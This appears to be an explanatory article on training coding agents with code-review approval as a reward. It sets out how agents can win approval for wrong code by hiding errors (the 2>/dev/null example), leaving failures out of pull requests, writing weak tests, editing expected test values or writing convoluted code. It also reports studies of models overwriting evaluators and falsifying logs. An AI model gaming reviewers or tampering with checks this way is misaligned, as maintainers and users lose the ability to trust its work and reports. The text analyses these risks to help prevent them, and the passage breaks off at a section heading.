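# Coding agents trained on review feedback: winning approval versus being correct

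## How code review becomes a training signal

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project's files, edits them, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. Code review is the older practice in which one programmer reads another's proposed change and decides whether to accept it into the project. People now review many changes submitted by agents, and a company can use their verdicts to train the next version of the agent. An agent trained this way can earn approval by writing code that works, or by writing faulty code and an explanation that together convince the reviewer to accept the change.

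### One pull request, from task to merge

*Research Update* (2025), a small study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, includes a task from stdlib-js, a large open-source JavaScript library. The task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting what a reader sees as a single character. An emoji with a skin tone looks like one character, but a computer stores it as several units, and JavaScript's ordinary slicing function can split it between those units.

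An agent with this task reads the repository (the project's files and their history), looks for related functions, writes the new one and runs some checks. It then opens a pull request, which is a code change submitted for review. The pull request contains a diff, which shows the changed lines, and a written description of what the change does. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes one such arrangement. The agent works for 1 to 30 minutes in an isolated copy of the project, then returns its changes with logs of the tests it ran. The user can then ask for revisions or open a pull request on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects.

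On many projects, a new pull request triggers automated tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The human who originally wrote the string function supplied 26 of them, including some for empty strings and negative positions. A reviewer, often one of the project's maintainers, then reads the diff and the description and leaves comments. The agent or its user revises the change, and this repeats until the reviewer approves or closes the request. Approval means the reviewer has decided to accept the change, but the code may still be wrong. Merging then adds the change to the main version of the project.

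Problems can surface after a change is merged, and someone then writes a follow-up fix or reverts (undoes) the change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents and 5,044 human ones from the same repositories and period. The odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes as for the human ones. Part of the difference could come from the tasks, since agents and people may have taken on different kinds of work.

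Reviewers' time is the scarce resource. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports that open pull requests at Apache DataFusion, an open-source project, went from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Creating a pull request now takes far less effort than reviewing one, which gives companies a commercial reason to want agents whose changes pass review quickly.

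### How a reward changes a model

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, some procedure gives the attempt a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model a right answer. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the reward, including unintended behaviour.

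For coding agents the reward often comes from tests: 1 if the code passes, 0 if it fails. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, describe how this works in training Xiaomi's MiMo models. The agent makes a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt i has a reward Rᵢ and an "advantage" Aᵢ, which sets how strongly training pushes that attempt's probability up or down:

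Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

Here R̄ is the average reward in the group. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one has −0.25. Training reinforces all four passing attempts equally, even if one is a tidy five-line fix and another needlessly rewrites half a file.

Collecting thousands of human judgements is expensive compared with running tests thousands of times, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements and use its predictions instead. The best-known use of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the output they prefer from each pair. The reward model gives each output a score, and its training adjusts the scores to fit those choices. In the usual formula, if two outputs score a and b, the predicted probability that people prefer the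 first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Developers then train the main model to produce outputs that score higher.

Such a score is a proxy reward, an easier-to-obtain measure used in place of what the developers want. If the people who made the comparisons all overlooked the same kind of problem, the reward model will tend to overlook it too, and the main model can earn reward by exploiting this.

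### Why developers want more than test results

Tests are cheap and hard to sway with presentation, but developers have reason to include reviewers in training because tests can miss problems that reviewers catch. METR's comparisons give the clearest evidence of this. In the 2025 study, an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the resulting pull requests and judged that none could be merged without further work. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. Four patches are very limited evidence, and the METR staff who judged them did not maintain the projects.

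The follow-up, METR (2026), was much stronger on both counts. Four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests by agents without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and nearly all had passed the automated grader of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests on fixes for real issues. Even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions, they would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches.

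The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the maintainers' merge rates by this baseline. After this adjustment, the agents' success rate was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automated grader, compared with 35 points before it. The maintainers rejected some patches over style and repository standards, and others because they broke other code or failed to fix the issue.

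METR does not read the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no chance to answer comments. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks. They approved only 68% of changes that had already passed review once, so a verdict depends partly on the reviewer and the circumstances, and anyone who trains on verdicts also trains on that variation.

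Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that the tests in a pull request check one specific change and may reject other valid solutions. METR checked 31 patches that had failed the grader, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where the grader had rejected valid work, so leniency was the bigger problem, at least in that sample.

The models in METR's study are now old. A more recent benchmark, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), uses criteria that open-source maintainers wrote to capture whether they would merge a patch. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Cognition sells its own coding agent. The benchmark's score is a weighted total over many criteria, with zero for a patch that fails an essential one, so it is not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. But the criteria cover things that a narrow test suite can easily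 miss, such as whether the agent fixed the same bug in a neighbouring piece of code. Lamb similarly complains that agents write "correct" code that solves the wrong problem or patches a symptom without fixing the cause. Reviewers can catch these problems, which is a good reason to include their judgement in the reward.

### Three routes from review to weights

A developer can fit a reward model to reviewers' verdicts, reward the agent directly for an outcome such as a merge, or train the agent to imitate changes that reviewers accepted. Each method loses different information.

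Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, come closest to a public example of a reward model built from review outcomes. They split about 38,000 conversations between users and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, into about 152,000 segments, each starting with a user's request and ending when the agent reported that it was finished. For 6% of segments, they knew whether the resulting pull request had merged. For 4%, they could compute "code survival", the fraction of the agent's lines from that segment that remained in the final merged diff. Another model labelled every segment for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or user frustration, so that they could also train on the majority of segments, which had no outcome data.

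The resulting "critic" predicts outcomes only modestly well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, the version with all 24 features scored 0.69 for code survival and 0.58 for merges. Wang and colleagues prefer survival as a label for this reason. Without the extra features, however, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.64, so survival's advantage depends on the training recipe. A critic trained only on benchmark test results did no better than guessing on either outcome, which fits METR's finding that code can pass tests without satisfying maintainers.

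A merge label attaches to the whole pull request, so it gives the agent credit for every segment, including work that the user threw away or repaired by hand before merging. Code survival corrects for some of this, but a surviving line shows only that nobody removed it before the merge. Wang and colleagues propose their critic as a reward for reinforcement learning, but they tested it only for choosing among finished attempts and selecting training examples. Neither test shows what an agent would do if it were trained to raise the critic's score.

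A coding agent could be trained without a reward model by giving it a reward of 1 when a maintainer merges its pull request and 0 when the maintainer closes it unmerged. No laboratory appears to have published a case of this, although Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns live user interactions into reward. A merge is a real decision by someone with a stake in the project, but the reward doesn't capture the reason for it. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) closely examined 717 agent-written pull requests from a pool of 9,799 that humans had reviewed. Clear failures by the agent accounted for only 35.7% of the rejections. Another 31.2% were due to workflow constraints, and the remaining third had no visible rationale. Among the merged pull requests, 15.4% had needed a reviewer's feedback or direct edits. A merge reward would therefore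 penalize agents for many things besides bad code and sometimes reward them for a reviewer's fixes.

Training on approval would also reward agents for fixes that do not work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports measurements of 30 merged changes that agents wrote to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine gave no significant gain or made the main workload slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not show that the fix did anything.

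Imitation uses no reward. The model sees an issue and the state of the code, and training makes the accepted edit more likely. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, started with 16.4 million pull requests from GitHub, discarded the unmerged ones along with other material they considered noise, and trained on about 2 million. With some further fine-tuning, their model beat a standard version of the same base model by 12.3 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. The training target is the finished edit, so the model gets no examples of changes that reviewers refused, and an accepted mistake counts as much as an accepted good fix. (A hybrid also exists, in which reinforcement learning rewards an attempt for its similarity to the known solution.)

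Imitation has one safety advantage over the other two routes. A model that copies accepted changes should reproduce the flawed ones that reviewers wrongly accepted about as often as they appear in the data. Reinforcement learning favours whichever of the agent's many attempts score well, so the agent can learn to regularly write code that prompts an error reviewers previously had little occasion to make.

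### What laboratories have disclosed

In May 2025 OpenAI announced codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, and said it had used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to produce code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences" (PR means pull request). OpenAI (2025) repeated the phrase in the model's safety documentation the same day. OpenAI did not say in either document how it measured those preferences. They could have come from reviewers' verdicts, paid comparisons, a model's ratings or something else, and these sources would carry quite different risks. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) listed conducting code reviews among the tasks used to train GPT-5-Codex, which is different from rewarding a model for passing review.

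Dong and colleagues are far more specific about how they train for "merge-ready" code. A patch that fails the tests cannot gain from looking good. A grader model inspects the passing patches, runs checks where needed and ranks them on criteria such as precision, unwanted side effects and fit with the project's conventions. Each passing attempt gets a quality factor f between 0 and 1, and training multiplies its advantage by f divided by the average f of the passing group. In the earlier example, if the four passing attempts have factors of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, their advantages change from 0.75 each to 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The total stays at 3, but the two better-ranked patches are now reinforced twice as strongly as the other two. In a controlled experiment on the smaller MiMo model, this method produced higher pass rates late in training than test rewards alone, with less text and fewer steps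 per task. Because the grader is a model, the agent learns to write patches that the model ranks highly, which human reviewers may or may not consider merge-ready.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. METR warned in 2025 that optimising for automatic scores, such as test results, could amplify reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. Approval reflects more than a test suite checks, but it is also a measure, and a reviewer can be persuaded in ways that a test cannot. When training raises an agent's approval rate, some of the gain may come from code that is more often correct, and some from wrong code that reviewers are more likely to accept.

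## Approval and correctness as separate quantities

To distinguish these two sources of a higher approval rate, a developer has to know how often the code is correct, how often reviewers approve correct code, and how often they approve wrong code.

### Three rewards

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward measures what the developers want. For code, it is 1 if the program does what the user asked for in all relevant cases and 0 otherwise. Thorough testing or experts with no time limit could determine it, but they cost too much for large-scale training. The human reward is the verdict of an individual evaluator with limited time. The training proxy is the automatic substitute for that verdict, such as a reward model's score, and is the only one of the three that the training algorithm uses.

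For the JavaScript string function, the oracle reward is 1 only if the function never splits a visible character. The human reward is 1 if the maintainer approves the pull request. The training proxy might be a model's prediction of that approval.

People short of time rely on shortcuts, miss subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long, and Wen and colleagues expect the proxy to inherit these weaknesses. An agent that exploits the proxy does not always fool people, however. If it finds code that scores well but looks plainly bad, maintainers reject the code and little harm follows. The worse outcome is that the proxy and the human reward both rise while the oracle reward doesn't. This is harder for the agent to reach, because it never observes the human reward during training and a trick that works on the proxy has to work on people too. (Wen and colleagues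 report an experiment in which this happened, and other researchers dispute it.)

### What raises an approval rate

Let p be the share of the agent's changes that are correct, t the share of correct changes that reviewers approve, and f the share of wrong changes that they approve, known as the false approval rate. Every approved change is either correct or wrong, so the approval rate A is the sum of two parts:

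A = p·t + (1 − p)·f

If the agent raises p by one percentage point, one change in every hundred goes from wrong to correct. The chance of approval for that change goes from f to t, so A rises by t − f points. If f rises by one point instead, only wrong changes are approved more often, and A rises by 1 − p points. A one-point rise in t raises A by p points, and it can be benign, for example when the agent explains a correct change more clearly.

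An agent trained on a careless reviewer's approval has little incentive to be correct. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of correct changes and 30% of wrong ones. Each percentage-point increase in the share of changes that are correct then raises the approval rate by 0.6 points. If the reviewer gets tired and starts approving 70% of wrong changes, the increase is only 0.2 points. A reviewer who cannot tell correct changes from wrong ones approves both at the same rate, so being correct more often does not raise the agent's approval rate.

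A strong agent has less to gain from fooling reviewers. If 95% of its changes are correct, a one-point rise in f, the share of incorrect changes that reviewers approve, adds only 0.05 points of approval, and a rise from 30% to 100% adds only 3.5. But p, the share of changes that are correct, depends on the tasks, and people tend to give stronger agents harder ones. The last few errors may also be the hardest to remove, which would make each further point of p harder to gain.

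The false approval rate, f, also changes as agents improve. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models answer problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge the answers without seeing the solutions. The judges caught a far smaller share of the errors that stronger models made, but accepted only a slightly larger share of their correct answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, cite a grader whose false approval rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model it was grading got stronger. These judges were models, not people, and the change did not come from training on their approval. A rise in f between generations of agents is therefore weak evidence that approval training caused it.

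The measured value of f also depends on which wrong code a developer uses to measure it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones a particular model tends to make. A test with planted bugs could show a low f for a reviewer who approves most of the agent's own mistakes.

The following invented numbers illustrate how approval and correctness can move in opposite directions when a developer trains an agent on approvals.

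| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct changes (p) | 50% | 45% |
| Approval of correct changes (t) | 90% | 95% |
| Approval of wrong changes (f) | 30% | 50% |
| Overall approval (A) | 60% | about 70% |
| Wrong share of approved changes | 25% | 39% |

Before training, 100 changes yield 45 correct approvals and 15 wrong ones, so 25% of approvals are wrong. After training, they yield 42.75 correct approvals and 27.5 wrong ones. The approval rate rises by about ten points, which would look like an improvement to a developer who tracked only approvals. Considered one at a time, the fall in p lowers the approval rate by 3 points, the rise in t adds about 2, and the rise in f adds 11.

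The false approval rate f can rise without p falling. Suppose that after training p is 70%, t is 95% and f is 60%. Although f has doubled, only 21% of the approved changes are wrong, down from 25%. Users of this agent get better code on average, but each mistake is twice as likely to pass review. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage the mistakes do.

### Which way training pushes

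The same quantities determine what training reinforces. In the method described earlier, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If the reward is approval, that average is A. A correct attempt then has an expected advantage of t − A, which equals (1 − p)(t − f), and a wrong attempt has an expected advantage of f − A, which equals −p(t − f). As long as reviewers approve correct code more often than wrong code, training pushes towards correct code on the whole.

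In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze a full training run and conclude that the model learns if t − f is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. They found the same boundary when they trained a small model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards. As long as t − f is positive, their theory predicts that errors in the reward slow learning without changing the final result. Reviewers surely do better than chance, so this is somewhat reassuring.

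However, the result treats all wrong code alike, and reviewers may accept one kind of bug far more often than another. If they approve a particular kind at rate g, its expected advantage is g − A. With A at 60%, a bug that reviewers approve 70% of the time becomes more common, even though they approve only 30% of wrong code overall. If correct code has a 90% approval rate, this bug should eventually become less common, because A rises above 70% as the agent improves. A bug with a 95% approval rate would not, since reviewers approve it more often than correct code.

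The difference between approval and correctness matters most on hard tasks. Suppose all 16 attempts at a task are wrong and the reviewer approves two of them. The average reward is 0.125, so the two approved attempts have an advantage of +0.875 and the rest have −0.125. Training has no correct attempt to reinforce, so it strengthens whatever got those two approved.

### Rewarding what the evaluator can see

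Time pressure is one reason why evaluators approve wrong code. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study another, which is that evaluators often see only part of what the agent did. Their model of RLHF goes as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the world passes through a sequence of states. The sequence has a true value, called the return G, which reflects everything the evaluator cares about.
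2. The evaluator sees only an observation of that sequence, such as a log file.
3. From the observation, the evaluator forms a belief about what happened, giving each possible sequence some probability.
4. The evaluator judges the observation by its expected return under this belief, G_obs, and usually prefers whichever of two observations has the higher G_obs.
5. The training algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw everything. It therefore learns G_obs in place of G and trains the agent to make G_obs as high as possible.

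A policy is an agent's way of choosing actions. Lang and colleagues write J for the average true return of a policy and J_obs for its average G_obs, so J measures how good the policy is and J_obs how good it looks. They then define two kinds of error. The overestimation error E⁺ of a sequence is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which it looks worse:

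E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways a policy can go wrong relative to a reference policy. In deceptive inflation, the average overestimation error and J_obs are both higher than under the reference, so the policy looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. In overjustification, the average underestimation error and J are both lower than under the reference. The policy gives the evaluator a more accurate picture of its good work but loses real value by doing so. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, which keeps the advisor well informed but leaves no time to plan the next steps.

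Both definitions also apply to approve-or-reject verdicts. Overestimation is the share of all changes that are wrong but approved, (1 − p)f, and underestimation is the share that are correct but rejected, p(1 − t). In the invented example, overestimation rises from 15% to 27.5% and underestimation falls from 5% to 2.25%. Approval rises while correctness falls, so the trained agent meets both definitions relative to the untrained one.

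Lang and colleagues' main result, Theorem 4.5, compares a policy that is optimal for J with one that is optimal for J_obs. If neither is optimal by the other's standard, the J_obs-optimal policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the J-optimal one. The proof uses the fact that J_obs − J always equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Moving from the J-optimal policy to the J_obs-optimal one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the difference grows, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall. A rise in overestimation together with the rise in J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation together with the fall in J is overjustification.

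Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. A worse policy can look optimal only if the evaluator's error shifts in its favour by at least as much as the policy loses in true value. In the invented example, correctness fell by 5 points while the gap between approval and correctness grew by about 15.

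The theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation and that the evaluator prefers options according to their expected return, with a fixed amount of randomness. It also assumes that RLHF has unlimited comparisons to learn from and that training finds an optimal policy for what RLHF learned. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not compute expected returns or hold beliefs about every detail of a complex environment.

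Even if all of this holds, the theorem establishes only what must be true of a worse policy if RLHF produces one. It does not establish that RLHF will produce one, or how large the loss would be. J_obs would equal J if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly. Reviewers do learn some of this about an agent, but their knowledge can go out of date when a new version arrives.

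Code review also fits the model imperfectly. A reviewer can usually see the whole diff, and may approve a bug because they lack the time or skill to follow the code, even though no information is missing. Lang and colleagues also leave out agents that tell the evaluator what happened, as a coding agent does in every pull request description. The model fits best where the reviewer has to guess, for example, which commands the agent ran or which failures it saw.

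### The hidden error message

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to the CUDA command to discard error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log shows only that the drivers were installed, just as it would if the agent had stopped after the drivers.

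Installing the drivers is worth 1 point and installing CUDA another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses a further r because the evaluator would object to it. An evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA assigns probability h to a hidden failure. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time, r is 5 and h is 20%.

| What the agent does | True value | How it looks to the evaluator |
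|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 1 | 5 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −1 |

A successful installation is worth 11 whether the agent logs errors or hides them, so the two policies differ only when the installation fails. A logged failure is worth −4, and the evaluator can see that. A hidden failure is worth −9, but the evaluator thinks there's an 80% chance that the agent just stopped after the drivers, which would be worth 1. The evaluator therefore estimates its value as 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9), or −1. In this example of deceptive inflation, the hidden failure looks better than the logged one, so RLHF selects the policy that hides errors.

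RLHF selects hiding whenever h is below 5 / (5 + r), which is 50% here. If the evaluator's suspicion rises to 80%, hiding looks worth only 2 and RLHF selects the honest installation, so suspicion solves the problem in this case.

It can also create a new one. Suppose the installation works only 20% of the time. Trying it is then worth −1 on average, while stopping after the drivers is worth 1, so the agent should stop. But an evaluator with 80% suspicion sees stopping as a probable cover-up and values it at −7. RLHF now selects the attempt with full logging, since a visible failure at least proves that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and the user loses 2 points of real value.

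Lang and colleagues show the same dilemma in a second example, in which an agent installs NumPy, a mathematics library for Python. A successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long log, which the user doesn't want. RLHF teaches the agent to skip the installation if the evaluator is too ready to read silence as success, and to produce the long log if the evaluator is too doubtful. Lang and colleagues also trained simple simulated agents on both examples. The agents' behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicted in the CUDA case, and with only four exceptions in the NumPy case.

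A coding agent has similar options. Suppose it writes the string function and finds in a private check that flag emoji still break. It can report this or leave the check out of the pull request. A reviewer who sees 20 passing tests and nothing about flags must guess whether the agent tried them. If reviewers usually assume that unmentioned cases work and penalize reported problems, the agent gets a higher reward by leaving the failure out. If they assume that unmentioned cases fail, it may get a higher reward by adding 40 unnecessary tests.

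### The argument in five premises

The argument that training on approval will raise the false approval rate can be set out in five premises:

1. Reviewers approve some wrong code.
2. Their mistakes follow patterns, so some kinds of wrong code pass more easily than others.
3. Training rewards approval, or a proxy for it.
4. On some tasks, the agent can exploit a pattern more easily than it can write correct code.
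5. No later signal takes the reward back when the code turns out to be wrong.

Each of the five can be disputed, but if all of them hold for a given agent, training should make exploitable mistakes more common, or at least keep them from disappearing.

**Reviewers approve some wrong code.** Many of these approvals may be deliberate. A maintainer may know that a fix misses a rare case and merge it anyway because it is better than nothing. Such an approval is a judgement about priorities and shouldn't count as an error, so the true f is lower, but probably not zero. A maintainer would have little reason to knowingly merge a performance fix that makes the software slower, and the study of 30 merged performance changes found some that did no good. Even if f is low at the start, training can raise it.

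**Reviewers' mistakes follow patterns**, which an agent can learn. Random errors would give it nothing to learn, and there is good evidence that models tolerate them. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes coding experiments with deliberately corrupted test results. Gupta and Joshi report that corrupting up to 15% of the results for whole groups of attempts lowered performance by less than 2 points. But these controlled experiments did not include persistent blind spots, a limitation stated in the paper.

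Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when a checker's errors have a pattern. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on how the answer looks, so that a model can learn to trigger it. They trained small models on arithmetic with a checker altered in various ways. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly affected the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

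Wrongly accepting answers was much more harmful. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with about 86% with an accurate checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The models began to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, rather than just adding the word to their usual working, and forgot how to do the sums. The checker made very few such mistakes at the start of training, so a low initial f is little reassurance. Gupta and Joshi also found that the model did not exploit the trigger when the checker accepted it only half the time, which fits the rule that a mistake spreads only if it receives more reward than the average attempt.

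Egashira and colleagues show that systematic errors can ruin training, but their arithmetic checker with a secret keyword is very different from a maintainer reading a diff. Whether human reviewers make such errors is a separate empirical question.

**Training rewards approval.** No laboratory has disclosed that it rewards an agent for human approval alone, and Xiaomi's method ranks only patches that pass the tests. The approval formula shows how much protection such a filter gives. If p now stands for the share of correct code among patches that pass the tests, a higher f gains little when a thorough test suite makes 1 − p small, but much more when the suite is weak.

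**Exploiting a pattern is sometimes easier than being correct.** But a capable agent with enough information may usually find that being right is the simplest way to get approval. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll make a version of this case in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They reran one of Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiments with several changes, including giving the model the full text the questions were about, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They still accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

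In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a much larger set (around a hundred per task). In the main model's runs, the original tests rewarded 2,821 solutions that the larger set would have failed, and on inspection about 48% of these were actually wrong. Yet the rate of such false passes did not grow over 400 training steps, and on new tasks the models trained on the original tests did only 0.2 percentage points worse than those trained on the larger set. The untrained models already produced the same wrong answers, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the models to make more of them.

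This is the best evidence against the argument, because the errors weren't planted and came from tests that people actually train on. But the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the tasks were short, and Zhang makes no claim beyond that scale. Presentation also doesn't affect the result of a fixed test suite, whereas a reviewer reads names, comments and descriptions, which gives an agent more ways to raise f. The premise looks most plausible for long, difficult tasks where correct attempts are rare, and least plausible for routine work the agent can already do well.

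An agent keeps the reward for an approved change that later proves wrong, unless the company uses later reverts and follow-up fixes to penalize the agent. This works only if the bug surfaces before the company finishes training and someone traces it to the right change. Mistakes that reviewers find hard to see may also take users a long time to notice.

### Honest error, test tampering and intent

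An agent can win approval for wrong code without exploiting its reviewers. The code may contain an honest error, which the agent would have made anyway and the reviewer happened to miss. In exploitation, the reward for getting past reviewers has made such mistakes more common or harder to see. A single pull request is usually not enough to tell the two apart.

Suppose the agent's string functions broke on flag emoji 20% of the time before training and still do afterwards. Those are honest errors, even if reviewers approve every one. If the rate has risen to 40% because reviewers never try flags, training has exploited a blind spot, although each faulty function looks the same as before. Zhang's results are a borderline case. The weak tests rewarded wrong programs, and all 55 distinct ones in the largest category looked like sincere attempts. They are closer to honest error because they did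 not become more frequent during training. If they had, they would have counted as exploitation.

An agent can tamper with a check by deleting a failing test or overwriting the program that computes its score. Gupta and Joshi treat this kind of access as a separate source of false rewards, alongside mistakes in the checker. In one study they summarize, a model that could overwrite its evaluator did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the tasks. No one was judging the model's work in that study. When an agent wins a reviewer's approval for wrong code, the review process is intact, but the reviewer mistakenly believes the code is correct.

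Tampering and persuasion can overlap. An agent may change the expected result in an existing test and explain in the description that the old value was out of date. If an automated check then passes and no one looks at the edit, this is tampering. If a reviewer reads the edit, believes the explanation and approves, the agent has won approval by persuasion, whether or not it deserved it. New tests that are too weak to detect the bug are also persuasion, since they leave the existing checks alone and make the change look better supported than it is.

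Lang and colleagues count a policy as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the agent intends to mislead anyone. In the CUDA example, the definition covers both a policy that discards error messages out of habit and one that plans around the evaluator. Wen and colleagues describe the misleading behaviour they study as "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it.

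One way to look for something closer to intent is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares copies of a model that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty with copies that believed the reverse. Early in reinforcement learning, the difference in how often they broke an explicit promise was modest, 40% against 24%. Late in training the gap was much larger, and the model that thought the grader rewarded honesty broke its promise only 9% of the time. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could falsify a log.

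An agent might write "all tests pass" after running only the tests for one file. It may be repeating a phrase it learned from human pull requests, or it may write this because reviewers approve more readily when they see it. If the agent made the claim less often when it believed its grader checked test logs, habit alone would be a poor explanation. That result would show that the agent responds to what the grader rewards, but not that it wants the reviewer to believe something false.

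## What reviewers miss and whether their errors follow patterns

The first two premises are that human reviewers approve some wrong code and that they miss some kinds of wrong code more often than others. Few would dispute the first, but the second needs evidence from human reviewers.

### Complexity

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test. Each of the 385 participants reviewed a set of code changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision, a small edit suggested in response to a reviewer's comment. Sites such as GitHub let people accept these suggestions with a single action. Singh and colleagues varied the complexity of the code (low or high) and the label on the revision (human or AI), and their analysis took into account whether the revision was correct. Each participant saw only one combination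 of complexity and label, so nobody could compare a revision labeled human with one labeled AI.

Singh and colleagues call accepting an incorrect revision "over-compliance", the mistake that the false approval rate measures. Participants made it more often when the code was complex. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but significance doesn't measure the size of the effect. The study found no statistical evidence that the label affected decisions or changed the effect of complexity. Labels could still matter, although a very large effect would probably have shown up among 385 people.

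The false approval rate f therefore depends on the code as well as the reviewer. Suppose all of an agent's attempts at a hard task are wrong, half of them simple and half convoluted, and reviewers approve 10% of the simple ones and 30% of the convoluted ones. The average reward is 0.2, so a simple attempt has an expected advantage of −0.1 and a convoluted one +0.1. Training on approval would push this agent towards convoluted code, even though none of its attempts are correct.

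The experiment leaves open several things that affect whether this would happen in practice. Reviewers may also reject correct code more often when it is complex, in which case an agent that can solve the task does best with a simple solution. A maintainer can ask for a simpler version, and METR's maintainers did turn down patches over style. Much of the complexity comes from the task and the surrounding code, which the agent doesn't choose. Accepting a small suggested edit is also a smaller decision than merging a whole pull request. The experiment is good evidence that reviewers' errors follow a pattern, but weaker evidence that an agent could benefit from that pattern.

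Singh and colleagues expected complexity to matter because it adds to the reviewer's mental load, which makes a ready-made suggestion more tempting. Other experiments also suggest that reviewers' main weakness is understanding the code. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, a summary of an experiment with review checklists, reports that reviewers' understanding of the code mattered more than the general guidance they received. Guidance did help with longer and more complex code, and short checklists worked better than demanding ones.

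*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) summarizes earlier trials of review tools. In one, 183 students carried out 915 reviews, some with a tool that turned reviewing into a game to motivate them. The game had no effect on the quality of their reviews. In another, 11 practitioners and students tried a tool that traces which other parts of a program a change affects. They worked quickly and found more bugs with it. The contrast suggests that giving reviewers information about the code may help more than trying to motivate them, though 11 people are too few to settle much.

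A diff shows only the lines that changed. If the agent's string function returns an empty string where an older one returned an error, the new code may look fine while a caller in another file stops working. Even a careful reviewer has no reason to object if they don't know about that caller. Reviewers would consistently miss bugs of this kind, so an agent could get incorrect code approved without making it complicated.

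### Duplicated code and polite comments

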